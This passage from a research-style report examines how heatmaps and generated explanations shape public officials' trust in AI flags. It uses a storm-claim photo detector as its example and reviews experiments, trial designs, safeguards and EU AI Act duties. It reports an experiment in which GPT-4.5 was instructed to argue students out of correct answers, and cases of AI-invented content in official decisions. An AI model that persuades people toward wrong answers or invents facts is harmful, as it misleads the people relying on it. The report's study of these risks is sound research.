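| Link to an earlier copy of the photograph | Yes, there would usually be no copy to link to | Informs about the answer |
| Warning that this photograph is unlike the training pictures | Often | Informs about the answer |
| General reason, such as "typical of AI editing" | No | Persuades |
| Success of heatmaps in a factory | No | Persuades |
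| The system's average accuracy | No | Informs about the system, and persuades if it reads as a verdict on this case |

*How good is my story?* (2024) makes a related distinction between statements that one can check against the SHAP table and assumptions that the language model adds from general knowledge. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite separate informing from persuading. The texts about falsified electricity data described the SHAP values faithfully and still misled the judges. An addition can also be informative, such as a note that the household normally uses far more electricity in January.

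Another of Martens and colleagues' methods explains why a system misclassified a picture. Their software blurred one object at a time until the classification changed, then gave GPT-4 this result and a description of the picture and asked for a story about what had happened. The story combines a measurement, that blurring a particular object changed the classification, with GPT-4's guess about why that object misled the system. More than 75% of participants found the stories at least as convincing as their own, and a reader could easily give the guess the same weight as the measurement.

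Explanations often persuade people even when no one intends them to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on advice from chatbots, suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while a source makes the answer easier to check.

The review also found that general warnings do little. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another. In another study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three tasks.

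For the storm detector, such a description might read, "This detector often flags genuine photographs that a phone has sharpened automatically." It would give the officer a reason to ask the claimant for the original file, and to be less suspicious of some flags than of others. No language model could write that sentence from the heatmap, because somebody would first have to test the detector on sharpened photographs.

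## Experiments with police officers and civil servants

In experiments, officials tend to trust AI advice more when it fits what they already think, and explanations have done little to change this. The evidence is limited. A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that gave serving officials both an attribution heatmap and generated text, although it may have missed one. The 2026 studies it found address related questions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining a drone-security system to its operators. *Value alignment in the public sector*, a survey experiment registered for May and June 2026, varies the management style officials work under and the values an AI system is said to have.

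### Text and visuals for patrol decisions

In the closest experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues gave retired Dutch police officers explanations of AI outputs as text, visuals or both. The 12 officers had left the force within the previous five years, mostly from senior positions. Serving officers were hesitant to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. Another 180 people without police experience, recruited online, did the same task.

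Participants chose which of several areas on a map should get a police patrol. They first read notes that stood in for an officer's diary and intelligence reports, and picked an area. A simulated AI assistant then picked one, and the participant made a final choice. Participants played eight rounds of up to three minutes each and saw their score only at the end.

One group saw only the assistant's choice, while the other groups also saw text, visuals or both. The text was a template filled in with the assistant's confidence, the main factors with their percentages, and a similar earlier case. The visuals presented the same information. No language model wrote the text, and the visuals were not heatmaps computed from a working model, so the experiment resembles the storm case only in combining text with visuals.

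After each round, participants rated their trust from −100 to 100. Officers who saw both formats averaged 61, compared with 41 for the other officers. But there were only about three officers per format, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so a few unusually trusting people could have produced it. Among the online participants, with 45 per format, the format made no detectable difference to trust (p = 0.48), but they rated the visuals and the combination as more useful than no explanation.

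If the officers really did trust the combination of text and visuals more, they had little reason to, because it contained nothing that either lacked on its own. They may have counted the same evidence twice.

No format improved any measure of appropriate trust in either group. Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures:

- whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice
- whether they relied on the assistant when it was better placed than they were, and on themselves when it was not
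- how often they switched to the assistant's choice
- how often their final choice agreed with the assistant's

The last two show only how much people relied on the assistant, since switching is a good idea only when the advice is right.

The assistant was right in four of the eight rounds, and the notes pointed to the right area in five. Officers chose correctly in four rounds on average, and the online participants in three. Both groups would have done better by ignoring the assistant and following the notes every time.

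The way the researchers set up the rounds weakens this evidence against explanations. They classed the assistant as trustworthy in four rounds and untrustworthy in the other four, depending on how much location data it had, but it was right in two rounds of each kind. Even someone who understood perfectly how good the assistant's data was could not have told its right choices from its wrong ones.

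Participants' comments suggest that they did little to check the assistant's answers, whether the explanations were clear or unclear. One officer liked the text's "public language rather than technical jargon" and said it had helped in deciding to follow the assistant, though plain wording is no evidence that a patrol area is the right one. Twelve of the online participants said they simply accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

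### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Half of the retired officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's choice. This habit helps prevent automation bias but still allows confirmation bias.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of searching for information oneself, and to follow that output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have documented it mainly in aviation and health care. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks and to discount information that doesn't.

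The two biases predict different things when the system contradicts the officer's first impression:

| The output | Officer's first impression | Automation bias predicts | Confirmation bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | The photograph looks fake | Officer accepts the flag | Officer accepts the flag |
| Wrong flag | The photograph looks genuine | Officer accepts the flag | Officer rejects the flag |
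| Right flag | The photograph looks genuine | Officer accepts the flag | Officer rejects the flag and misses the forgery |

A wrong flag with an explanation would also affect the two kinds of officer differently. An officer with automation bias might take the mere presence of a heatmap and text as a sign that the system has done the checking. An officer with confirmation bias would use the remark about unnatural texture as a reason to refuse if they already doubted the claimant, but would probably dismiss it if they thought the photograph was genuine.

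*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested these predictions on 124 Dutch police officers with current or past experience of street-level work. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A simulated AI system recommended one of the two. The officers made 294 decisions in total.

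The researchers knew from interviews with police which of the two places officers would usually prefer. For example, cash machine robbers almost always flee by motorway, so officers would want to go to the place near the motorway. The system recommended either the preferred place or the other one, with or without a one-sentence explanation. The table shows how much officers trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

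| The advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it agreed with their own judgment. Explanations raised trust by an average of 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval was −0.13 to 0.40, so a modest benefit remains possible. In the table, any benefit appears to be for advice that contradicts the officer, but the difference between the two rows could easily be due to chance.

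Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms their own judgement, but the evidence about what officers did is less direct than the evidence about trust. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, but an officer who went to the place near the motorway might have gone there anyway. A comparison with officers who received no advice would have helped to settle this, but the researchers left that group out of their analysis because it did not suit their hypotheses.

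Selten and colleagues also sorted the advice by whether it matched police judgement, not by whether it was right, so the results can't show how many wrong recommendations officers would catch. They expect officers to correct a faulty system when it contradicts their experience, but not when its errors match their own prejudices. For the same reason, a fairer system might not easily change officers' minds.

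Most claims officers will have no strong view on whether pixels look generated, but they may well have one about the claimant. If they already find a household suspicious, they may accept a wrong flag on its photograph because it fits their suspicion, even though that suspicion had nothing to do with the image.

### Overruling a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested advice without explanations, so their results show only how people treat a score on its own.

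Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to follow. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

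| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants overruled the score whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they defined as deferring more to an algorithm than to a person.

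It is less clear whether the participants decided well, because there was no correct answer to compare their decisions with. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate, so overruling it could mean relying on it too little.

Participants also had to weigh a bare number against a written evaluation, and they mostly followed the evaluation. In the storm case, the system's output comes with a written reason. Clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study agreed more often with advice explained in text, so officers might also find a score harder to overrule when it comes with a fluent sentence.

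The second and third experiments also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed this teacher 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the name was Dutch. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.08, or 0.04 in the planned one-sided test). The difference was no larger when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

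Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan surname 5.0% of the time and the one with the Dutch surname 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is a scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021, the month before the survey. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its criteria, to flag childcare benefit applications for extra scrutiny. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with a migration background, and demanded as much as tens of thousands of euros back.

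A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and human experts was smaller and not significant (6.9% and 8.8%). So the reluctance to follow an algorithm may have been a temporary reaction to the news. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly in a survey run by a panel with links to the government.

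The scandal itself is a reason not to find these experiments very reassuring. Tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information, but the Dutch data protection authority still ruled that both the automatic selection and the individual investigations had been discriminatory. Survey participants also have no backlog or manager, and they face no consequences for overruling a score.

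Deference may also grow with experience. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots and clinicians have long worked with automation that is usually right, while most of their participants had little experience with algorithms. An officer who has seen the storm system's flags confirmed many times might check the next one less carefully than an officer in their first week on the job.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing, in their real work, whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This fits the finding that officials do not follow scores automatically, but it offers little reassurance that they would question a high score, such as 0.92 for a photograph.

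### Catching wrong suggestions

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested more directly whether people notice mistakes. For *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues gave participants 30 asylum and residence permit applications to grant or reject. Participants received the relevant legislation and decided either without help or with a suggestion from a machine-learning system or a system of written rules.

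The machine-learning system gave a suggestion and a confidence score. The rule system let participants look up the rules and data behind its suggestion. The system used these rules to produce the suggestion, so they could not misrepresent how it was reached, as a heatmap can. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| Participants | No suggestion | Machine learning | Visible rules |
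|---|---|---|---|
| Had never applied for a permit | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Had applied for a permit | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Participants made the most correct decisions with visible rules. Across both groups, they got 4.2 of the 30 cases wrong with rules and about 5.4 with machine learning. If all of these errors came from accepting wrong suggestions, participants accepted 28% of the wrong suggestions with rules and 36% with machine learning. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because participants may also have rejected correct suggestions.

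It is odd that the suggestions helped at all, because a suggestion on a yes-or-no question that is wrong half the time is about as informative as a coin toss. The benefit probably came from what participants saw alongside the suggestions, such as the rules, or from being prompted to look at a case again.

The rules are a good example of an explanation people can check, because a participant could compare a rule with the legislation and the application and see that it didn't fit the case. The municipality could do something similar for simple conditions, such as whether a claim arrived before the deadline. A detector of AI-generated images has no comparable rule that an officer could look up.

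The difference between the two systems is less certain than the general benefit of help. Janssen and colleagues tested all three conditions together, so they did not establish that rules were better than machine learning. The displays also differed in more than transparency, because only the machine-learning system showed a certainty figure.

Most participants were master's students on courses that prepare people for government work, and only a few were civil servants. Participants counted as experienced if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit, as the international students had. The experienced group's advantage of 3.3 cases was larger than any benefit from the systems, which suggests that knowing the subject matters a great deal. But their experience was as applicants, not officials, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

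People can also miss mistakes because an explanation takes their attention away from the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a prototype that suggests changes to nurses' shifts. Eye-tracking showed that participants who received explanations looked longer at the explanation area and less at the shift plan. Several said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but they did not accept significantly more of it or feel more confident in their decisions.

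The researchers suspect that participants read the explanation instead of checking for themselves. In the storm case, an officer might likewise study the red patch and the text but forget to look at the rest of the photograph or the claim form.

### What employment staff want explained

For *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024) invited five employees of Estonia's unemployment insurance fund to a one-day workshop to design better explanations for OTT, an AI system they already used. OTT predicts whether an unemployed person will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. The employees' wishes for explanations were very practical. A workshop with five people from one department can't show which explanations improve decisions, but the participants were officials discussing a system they use at work.

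They generally trusted OTT, partly because they trusted its developers and partly because its predictions usually agreed with their own. The second reason resembles the police officers' preference for advice that matched their judgement. But they rarely used its predictions in conversations with clients. One said that being unable to explain the reasons would make a bad impression. Their questions fell into three groups:

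- why the system had made this prediction, and why a particular factor mattered
- what the client could change to improve the prediction
- how the system works and how to interpret its output

A heatmap would answer hardly any of these questions, for the same reasons as in the storm case.

The participants worked in two groups, which independently chose text over graphics. Their software already showed them many graphics, and they could work faster with text. One said, "I'm glad when I can just read some text". They wanted to open an explanation only when they needed it, and to copy it into a client's action plan with one click.

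Copying the explanation would save time, but it would also put any mistake in it on file. One of the example texts that participants wrote explained that a client without a driving licence would find it harder to get work because fewer workplaces were within reach. This reason is sensible, but a list of influential factors does not contain it.

Speed is a good reason to prefer text, but a preference for text, like that of Kayser and colleagues' participants, doesn't show that people make better decisions with it. A button that opens the explanation also has a drawback, because staff who expect to agree with the system may never press it.

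After the workshop, one participant expected to use OTT more. Greater use may be an improvement if the predictions are good and the staff had been ignoring them. Weitz and colleagues did not measure whether participants had become better at recognising poor predictions.

### Citizens who receive an explained recommendation

Explanations had a much clearer effect on members of the public. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, on a mock version of a Dutch police tool for reporting online fraud. In the first experiment, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

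The researchers suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This would be good for relations between citizens and the police, but a poor explanation could then win trust almost as easily as a good one.

The experiments could not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because they could not compare trust in right and wrong advice. Every participant saw the same recommendation, according to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research.

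These results differ from those of Selten and colleagues' experiment with police officers, even though the same Dutch research grant funded both projects. The difference may partly reflect sample size, since an experiment with only 124 officers could have missed a modest effect that would have been visible among 717 citizens. The explanations and tasks were also different.

Another likely reason is that the officers could compare the advice with their professional experience. They knew how robbers escape, so one more sentence from the system made little difference. Most citizens have no such experience with fraud reports and may have only the explanation to judge by.

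A claims officer could be in either position, depending on the statement. An officer who knows roofs may reject a statement that a storm could not have torn tiles off in that pattern. The same officer has no such knowledge to check a statement about unnatural texture in the pixels. The officer may respond to that statement more as the citizens did, in which case the explanation would raise trust most where the officer is least able to check it.

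## Trialling an explanation in a public office and preventing misuse

An office can test a heatmap or generated text on old claims before officers use it on live ones, to find out whether the explanation makes them accept wrong flags. Such a trial takes little technical skill, but the office has to collect cases the system got wrong and count the decisions on those cases separately.

### Setting up the trial

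The office starts with past claims where something other than the system, such as an inspection or the original image file, established whether the photograph was forged. It can't use claims that officers refused because of a flag, since nobody found out whether the flag was right. If inspectors visited only flagged addresses, the office won't know which forgeries the system missed. In that case, it can either run the trial on flagged photographs alone or first investigate a random sample of the unflagged ones.

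The collection needs enough system errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the system was wrong about 51, so 200 claims drawn at random would contain only about ten errors. The office should add more claims that the system got wrong, and correct for this when it estimates accuracy in daily work. The explanations should come from the same versions of the detector and language model that officers will use. The office should keep the bad explanations, including awkward texts, because otherwise it will learn how officers respond to a better system than the one they are getting.

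Next, the office randomly assigns officials to four groups, which see the advice without an explanation, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. All groups get the same cases and advice. A fifth group could see text written for a different case, to test whether the content of the text matters. Lukassen and colleagues tried this control on language models.

A small municipality won't have enough officers to test each format on a separate group. Mehrotra and colleagues had 12 retired police officers, or about three per format. Several municipalities could run the trial together, or each official could see all four formats on different cases, as the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study did. Officials who see every format may carry over what they learn from one to the next, which is why *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) used separate groups.

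Officials then judge each photograph twice, before and after they see the advice. Matschak and colleagues count *positive consultations*, in which an official abandons a wrong judgement for correct advice, and *negative consultations*, in which an official abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice. Without the first judgement, the office couldn't tell whether the text had misled an official or the official had already made the same mistake.

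Asking for a first judgement may also change the second, because it makes officers look at the photograph before the heatmap. If the office doesn't plan to require a first judgement in daily work, the trial will test a safer procedure than the real one. One solution is to ask only half of each group for one and compare the two halves.

Officials shouldn't learn the right answers during the trial unless they would also learn them in daily work, since feedback affects how much people rely on advice. The office should record whether officials ask for the original file or look at other documents. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately, because people can doubt an answer and still act on it. The office could also ask officials to write down a reason for each decision, then count how many copy it from the generated text.

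### A trial with 200 cases

Suppose the advice is right in 160 of the 200 cases and wrong in 40, and officials can only accept or reject it. The table compares advice with and without generated text.

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed (of 160)** | 136 (85%) | 152 (95%) |
| **Wrong advice followed (of 40)** | 16 (40%) | 26 (65%) |
| **Correct decisions (of 200)** | 160 (80%) | 166 (83%) |

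With the text, officials accept 65% of the system's errors instead of 40%. The total in the last row improves only because the system is right in four cases out of five. A manager who saw only that row would probably introduce the text.

If the system later gets half its cases wrong, perhaps because image generators have improved, officers with the same habits would decide correctly 72.5% of the time without the text and 65% with it. The text lowers accuracy whenever the advice is right less than about 71% of the time. About 27% of the storm system's flags were right, so on those flags officers would decide correctly 67% of the time without the text and 51% with it.

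The judgements officials made before seeing the advice show where the extra errors come from. Suppose that in each group, these first judgements already matched 12 of the 40 wrong outputs, and officials did not change them. Wrong advice then overturned four correct judgements in the group without generated text and 14 in the group with it.

Even with 40 errors, the estimate is fairly rough. If each group made one decision per case, the 95% interval for the 25-point rise would run from about 4 to 46 points. Having several officials judge each case would narrow the interval, but by less than if the decisions were all independent, because decisions by the same official tend to be similar.

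A real claims officer can also send an inspector, so the trial should report inspections as a third outcome, alongside following the flag and rejecting it. If wrong flags lead mostly to inspections, the text adds expense and delay, but fewer honest households lose their claims than if officers had followed those flags.

### Copying generated text into the file

An official may paste the generated text into the case file as the reason for the decision, just as the Estonian employment staff wanted to copy explanations into a client's plan. In the storm case, the remark about unnatural texture would then become the municipality's formal reason for refusing a household.

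No experiment seems to have counted how often officials do this with explanations of AI outputs, but other kinds of generated text have ended up in official decisions without a proper check. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist. Powell (2026), an immigration columnist, reports that the refusal letter gave a mismatch in her job duties as a reason. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* (2026), the duties attributed to her included "wiring and assembling control circuits". The department had added a notice that an officer had verified all generated content.

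Adé's lawyer blames the AI for inventing the duties. A mix-up between two applicants' files could have produced a similar letter, but either way the officer's check failed.

Courts have overturned other decisions for similar reasons. *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that a South African court set aside a labour dispute ruling because the commissioner had cited a judgment that did not exist. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that India's Gujarat High Court quashed a tax officer's order that relied on AI-generated judgments.

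Cases like these reach the news because somebody noticed the error, so they can't show how common such errors are. Better figures come from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, where a language model summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In a pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries after the rollout in April 2026, and 45 failed.

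That is 22%, although the later checks may have used a different standard or sample from the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) also reports that subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it took these figures from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

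### Heatmaps as proof and as confirmation

There seems to be no published experiment or court case about an official presenting a heatmap as proof. This could plausibly happen, because a red patch in a refusal letter looks like a forensic result. The office may not have tested the heatmap at all, which a claimant could discover by asking how it was tested.

There is only indirect evidence that officials use explanations to confirm what they already think. Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement, but the experiment did not measure how they used the explanation. A trial that records officials' first judgements could help settle this. If an explanatory text makes officials more confident about wrong flags they already agreed with, but rarely changes their minds when they disagree, they are probably using it as confirmation.

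### Shifting responsibility to the system

Officials may also come to feel that the system is responsible for a decision they made themselves. Matschak and colleagues studied this with 200 online participants, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system then gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw a chart of SHAP contributions. The researchers altered some inputs so the system was right only half the time, and participants never learned whether their own answers were right.

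On average, participants switched from a right judgement to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 1.0 of the 12 cases, and from a wrong judgement to a right one in 0.6, so the advice made their judgements slightly less accurate overall. Afterwards, they rated statements such as "I believe that the task outcome is the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Those who assigned more responsibility to the AI had also switched to wrong advice more often (correlation 0.32).

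The researchers conclude that explanations make a system seem more transparent, which shifts responsibility towards it and leads people to accept more wrong advice. But only the explanation was randomly assigned. Receiving one had a correlation of 0.10 with responsibility attributed to the system and 0.11 with switches to wrong advice, and in a sample of 200, either could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated responsibility after the task, so some may have blamed the system because they had followed its advice, rather than followed the advice because they saw the system as responsible.

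So the experiment is a good reason to ask officers about responsibility in a trial, but only weak evidence that explanations change how responsible people feel. The stakes were also low, since participants were pricing cars online. An officer who signs a refusal might feel more responsible than they did, or might welcome the chance to share the blame.

The organisation usually remains legally responsible, whatever the officer feels. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information.

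### Safeguards compared

Feedback on errors has the clearest measured effect of the safeguards below. The figures for it come from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). None of the measurements comes from officials using heatmaps.

| Safeguard | Measured effect | Main doubt for the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on errors | People accepted a wrong answer 21% of the time instead of 48%, after four earlier errors | Feedback on a mostly right system may have the opposite effect |
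| Judging before seeing the advice | People who judged first still switched to wrong advice | Without a comparison group, the benefit is unknown |
| General disclaimer | No detectable effect on medical students' use of diagnostic advice | It applies equally to right and wrong flags |
| Marking uncertain words | Changed people's behaviour in some studies | The language model's uncertainty is not the detector's |
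| Citing sources | More reliance on right answers and less on wrong ones | A photograph of a roof rarely has a source to cite |
| Withholding text that fails its check | Fewer errors reach readers, but the effect on decisions is unknown | A text can pass the check and still mislead |

In the experiment behind the first row, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about.

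After GPT-4.5 had been wrong four times, it talked 48% of students who had received no feedback out of their right answer. The figure was 21% among students whom Jones and colleagues had told the correct answer after each conversation. Students without feedback hardly noticed that the advice was bad.

But feedback also led students to trust an assistant that had been right so far. After giving four right answers, the assistant talked 67% of students with feedback out of a right answer, compared with 38% of those without. The same could happen in an office whose system is usually right, so its feedback should describe the system's errors as well as count its successes.

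Feedback may also help less when people are unsure. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues used the questions that students felt least confident about. Even with feedback, and after four wrong answers in a row, GPT-4.5 persuaded 61% of students. Claims officers would probably be unsure too, and they would wait weeks for an inspector's report, whereas the students learned the answer immediately.

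The other half of the students received a one-line answer without an argument. It persuaded them only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation. All of these final answers were wrong, so the bare answer was safer. This somewhat supports showing officers a plain template with measurements instead of a persuasive paragraph, although a conversation differs from a paragraph in many ways.

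Asking officials to make their own judgement first is sensible and takes little effort, but participants in both experiments did this and many still abandoned correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that researchers have tested similar steps with nutrition advice, but an office would do better to measure the effect on its own staff.

One way to mark uncertainty is to highlight the words that the language model generated with the least confidence, and Blanchard and colleagues report that this has changed users' behaviour. In the storm case, the model might have high confidence in "unnatural" as the word after "looks", but that confidence doesn't indicate whether the photograph is forged. A warning that the photograph differs from the detector's training pictures would be more useful to an officer.

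The evidence on sources is also less consistent than it appears in the table. In one study in the same review, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

Matschak and colleagues propose reminding people that the final decision is theirs, and requiring a written justification from anyone who changes their mind after seeing the explanation. They tested neither idea. The written justification seems more promising, as long as officers can't paste the generated text into it.

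### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It is unclear whether a detector that checks photographs for a storm grant counts as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the question in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to complete them.

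Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

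Neither article requires a heatmap or generated text. If a generated text led officers to accept 65% of wrong flags instead of 40%, it would be a poor way to satisfy Article 14, even if they found it clear.

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If a public authority's system is already in use by then and its design doesn't change significantly, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

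Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, points out that this right covers decisions with a human involved, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated ones.

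Article 86 appears to apply already. Article 113, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a general date of 2 August 2026, and its exceptions do not include the chapter containing Article 86. But the rules defining high-risk systems start only in December 2027, and the provision giving older systems extra time refers to the whole Act. An office could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until one of the later dates, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

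The duty to train staff has become weaker. Until July 2026, organisations had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### Guidance to people who decide cases

Quebec's courts have given their judges a much more specific rule than anything in the AI Act. The courts adopted it after a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision had cited non-existent cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises the ten-page guidelines. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons.

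The guidelines are for judges, but a claims office could easily adapt them. Officers could have a language model correct the spelling in a refusal letter, but would have to write the reasons themselves. The office would need a separate rule for the detector's score and heatmap, because a detector is not generative AI. For example, the rule could ban officers from refusing a claim solely because it was flagged.

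Written guidance is not enough if officials don't follow it. The British government has an AI Playbook for its departments, but Open Rights Group found no effort to make the Home Office's asylum tools comply with it.

### What a person contesting a decision needs

A claimant first needs to know that AI played a part in the decision. Asylum claimants in the UK do not learn that a language model has summarised their interview. As Illingworth points out, they may correct the interview record but cannot see the summary, so they cannot correct the version that the official reads. The storm claimant could be in the same position if the office disclosed the photograph but withheld the heatmap and text.

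The claimant also needs a reason they can check against facts they know. Adé could see that the refusal was wrong because she knew what her job was. A household that reads "the texture along the roof edge looks unnatural" can only reply that the roof looked like that. The heatmap would give them little more to dispute.

An expert could challenge the flag, but would need the exact file the detector received and would need to know the detector's version and how the office converted the photograph. A different file format alone can change a detector's result. The expert would also need to know how many of the office's earlier flags turned out to be wrong.

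The explanation also lacks any record of what the officer did. Adé's lawyer told the Toronto Star, "I would love to see what the officer saw." In an earlier Canadian case, a man argued that immigration officials had refused his work permit using AI in Chinook, a program for displaying and processing applications. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the judge rejected his argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. The immigration department says Chinook doesn't use AI for decisions.

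Law360 Canada reports that Canadian courts continue to accept such tools where a human officer remains responsible for the final decision. Claimants who can prove only that software was involved may therefore lose. Their case would be stronger if the file showed that the officer had looked only at the flag, so offices have good reason to record what officers checked and when.

Finally, the claimant needs a way to supply better evidence before the office decides. A letter about the torn roof could read:

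> We have not yet decided your claim. Software flagged one of your photographs as possibly AI-generated. Inspectors confirmed 27 of the last 100 flags of this kind. You can send us the original file or more photographs, and an inspector will visit to look at the roof. You can ask for a copy of everything the officer used.

If the inspector finds no storm damage, the office can give that finding as its reason for refusing the claim, and the household can dispute it with a report from a roofer.
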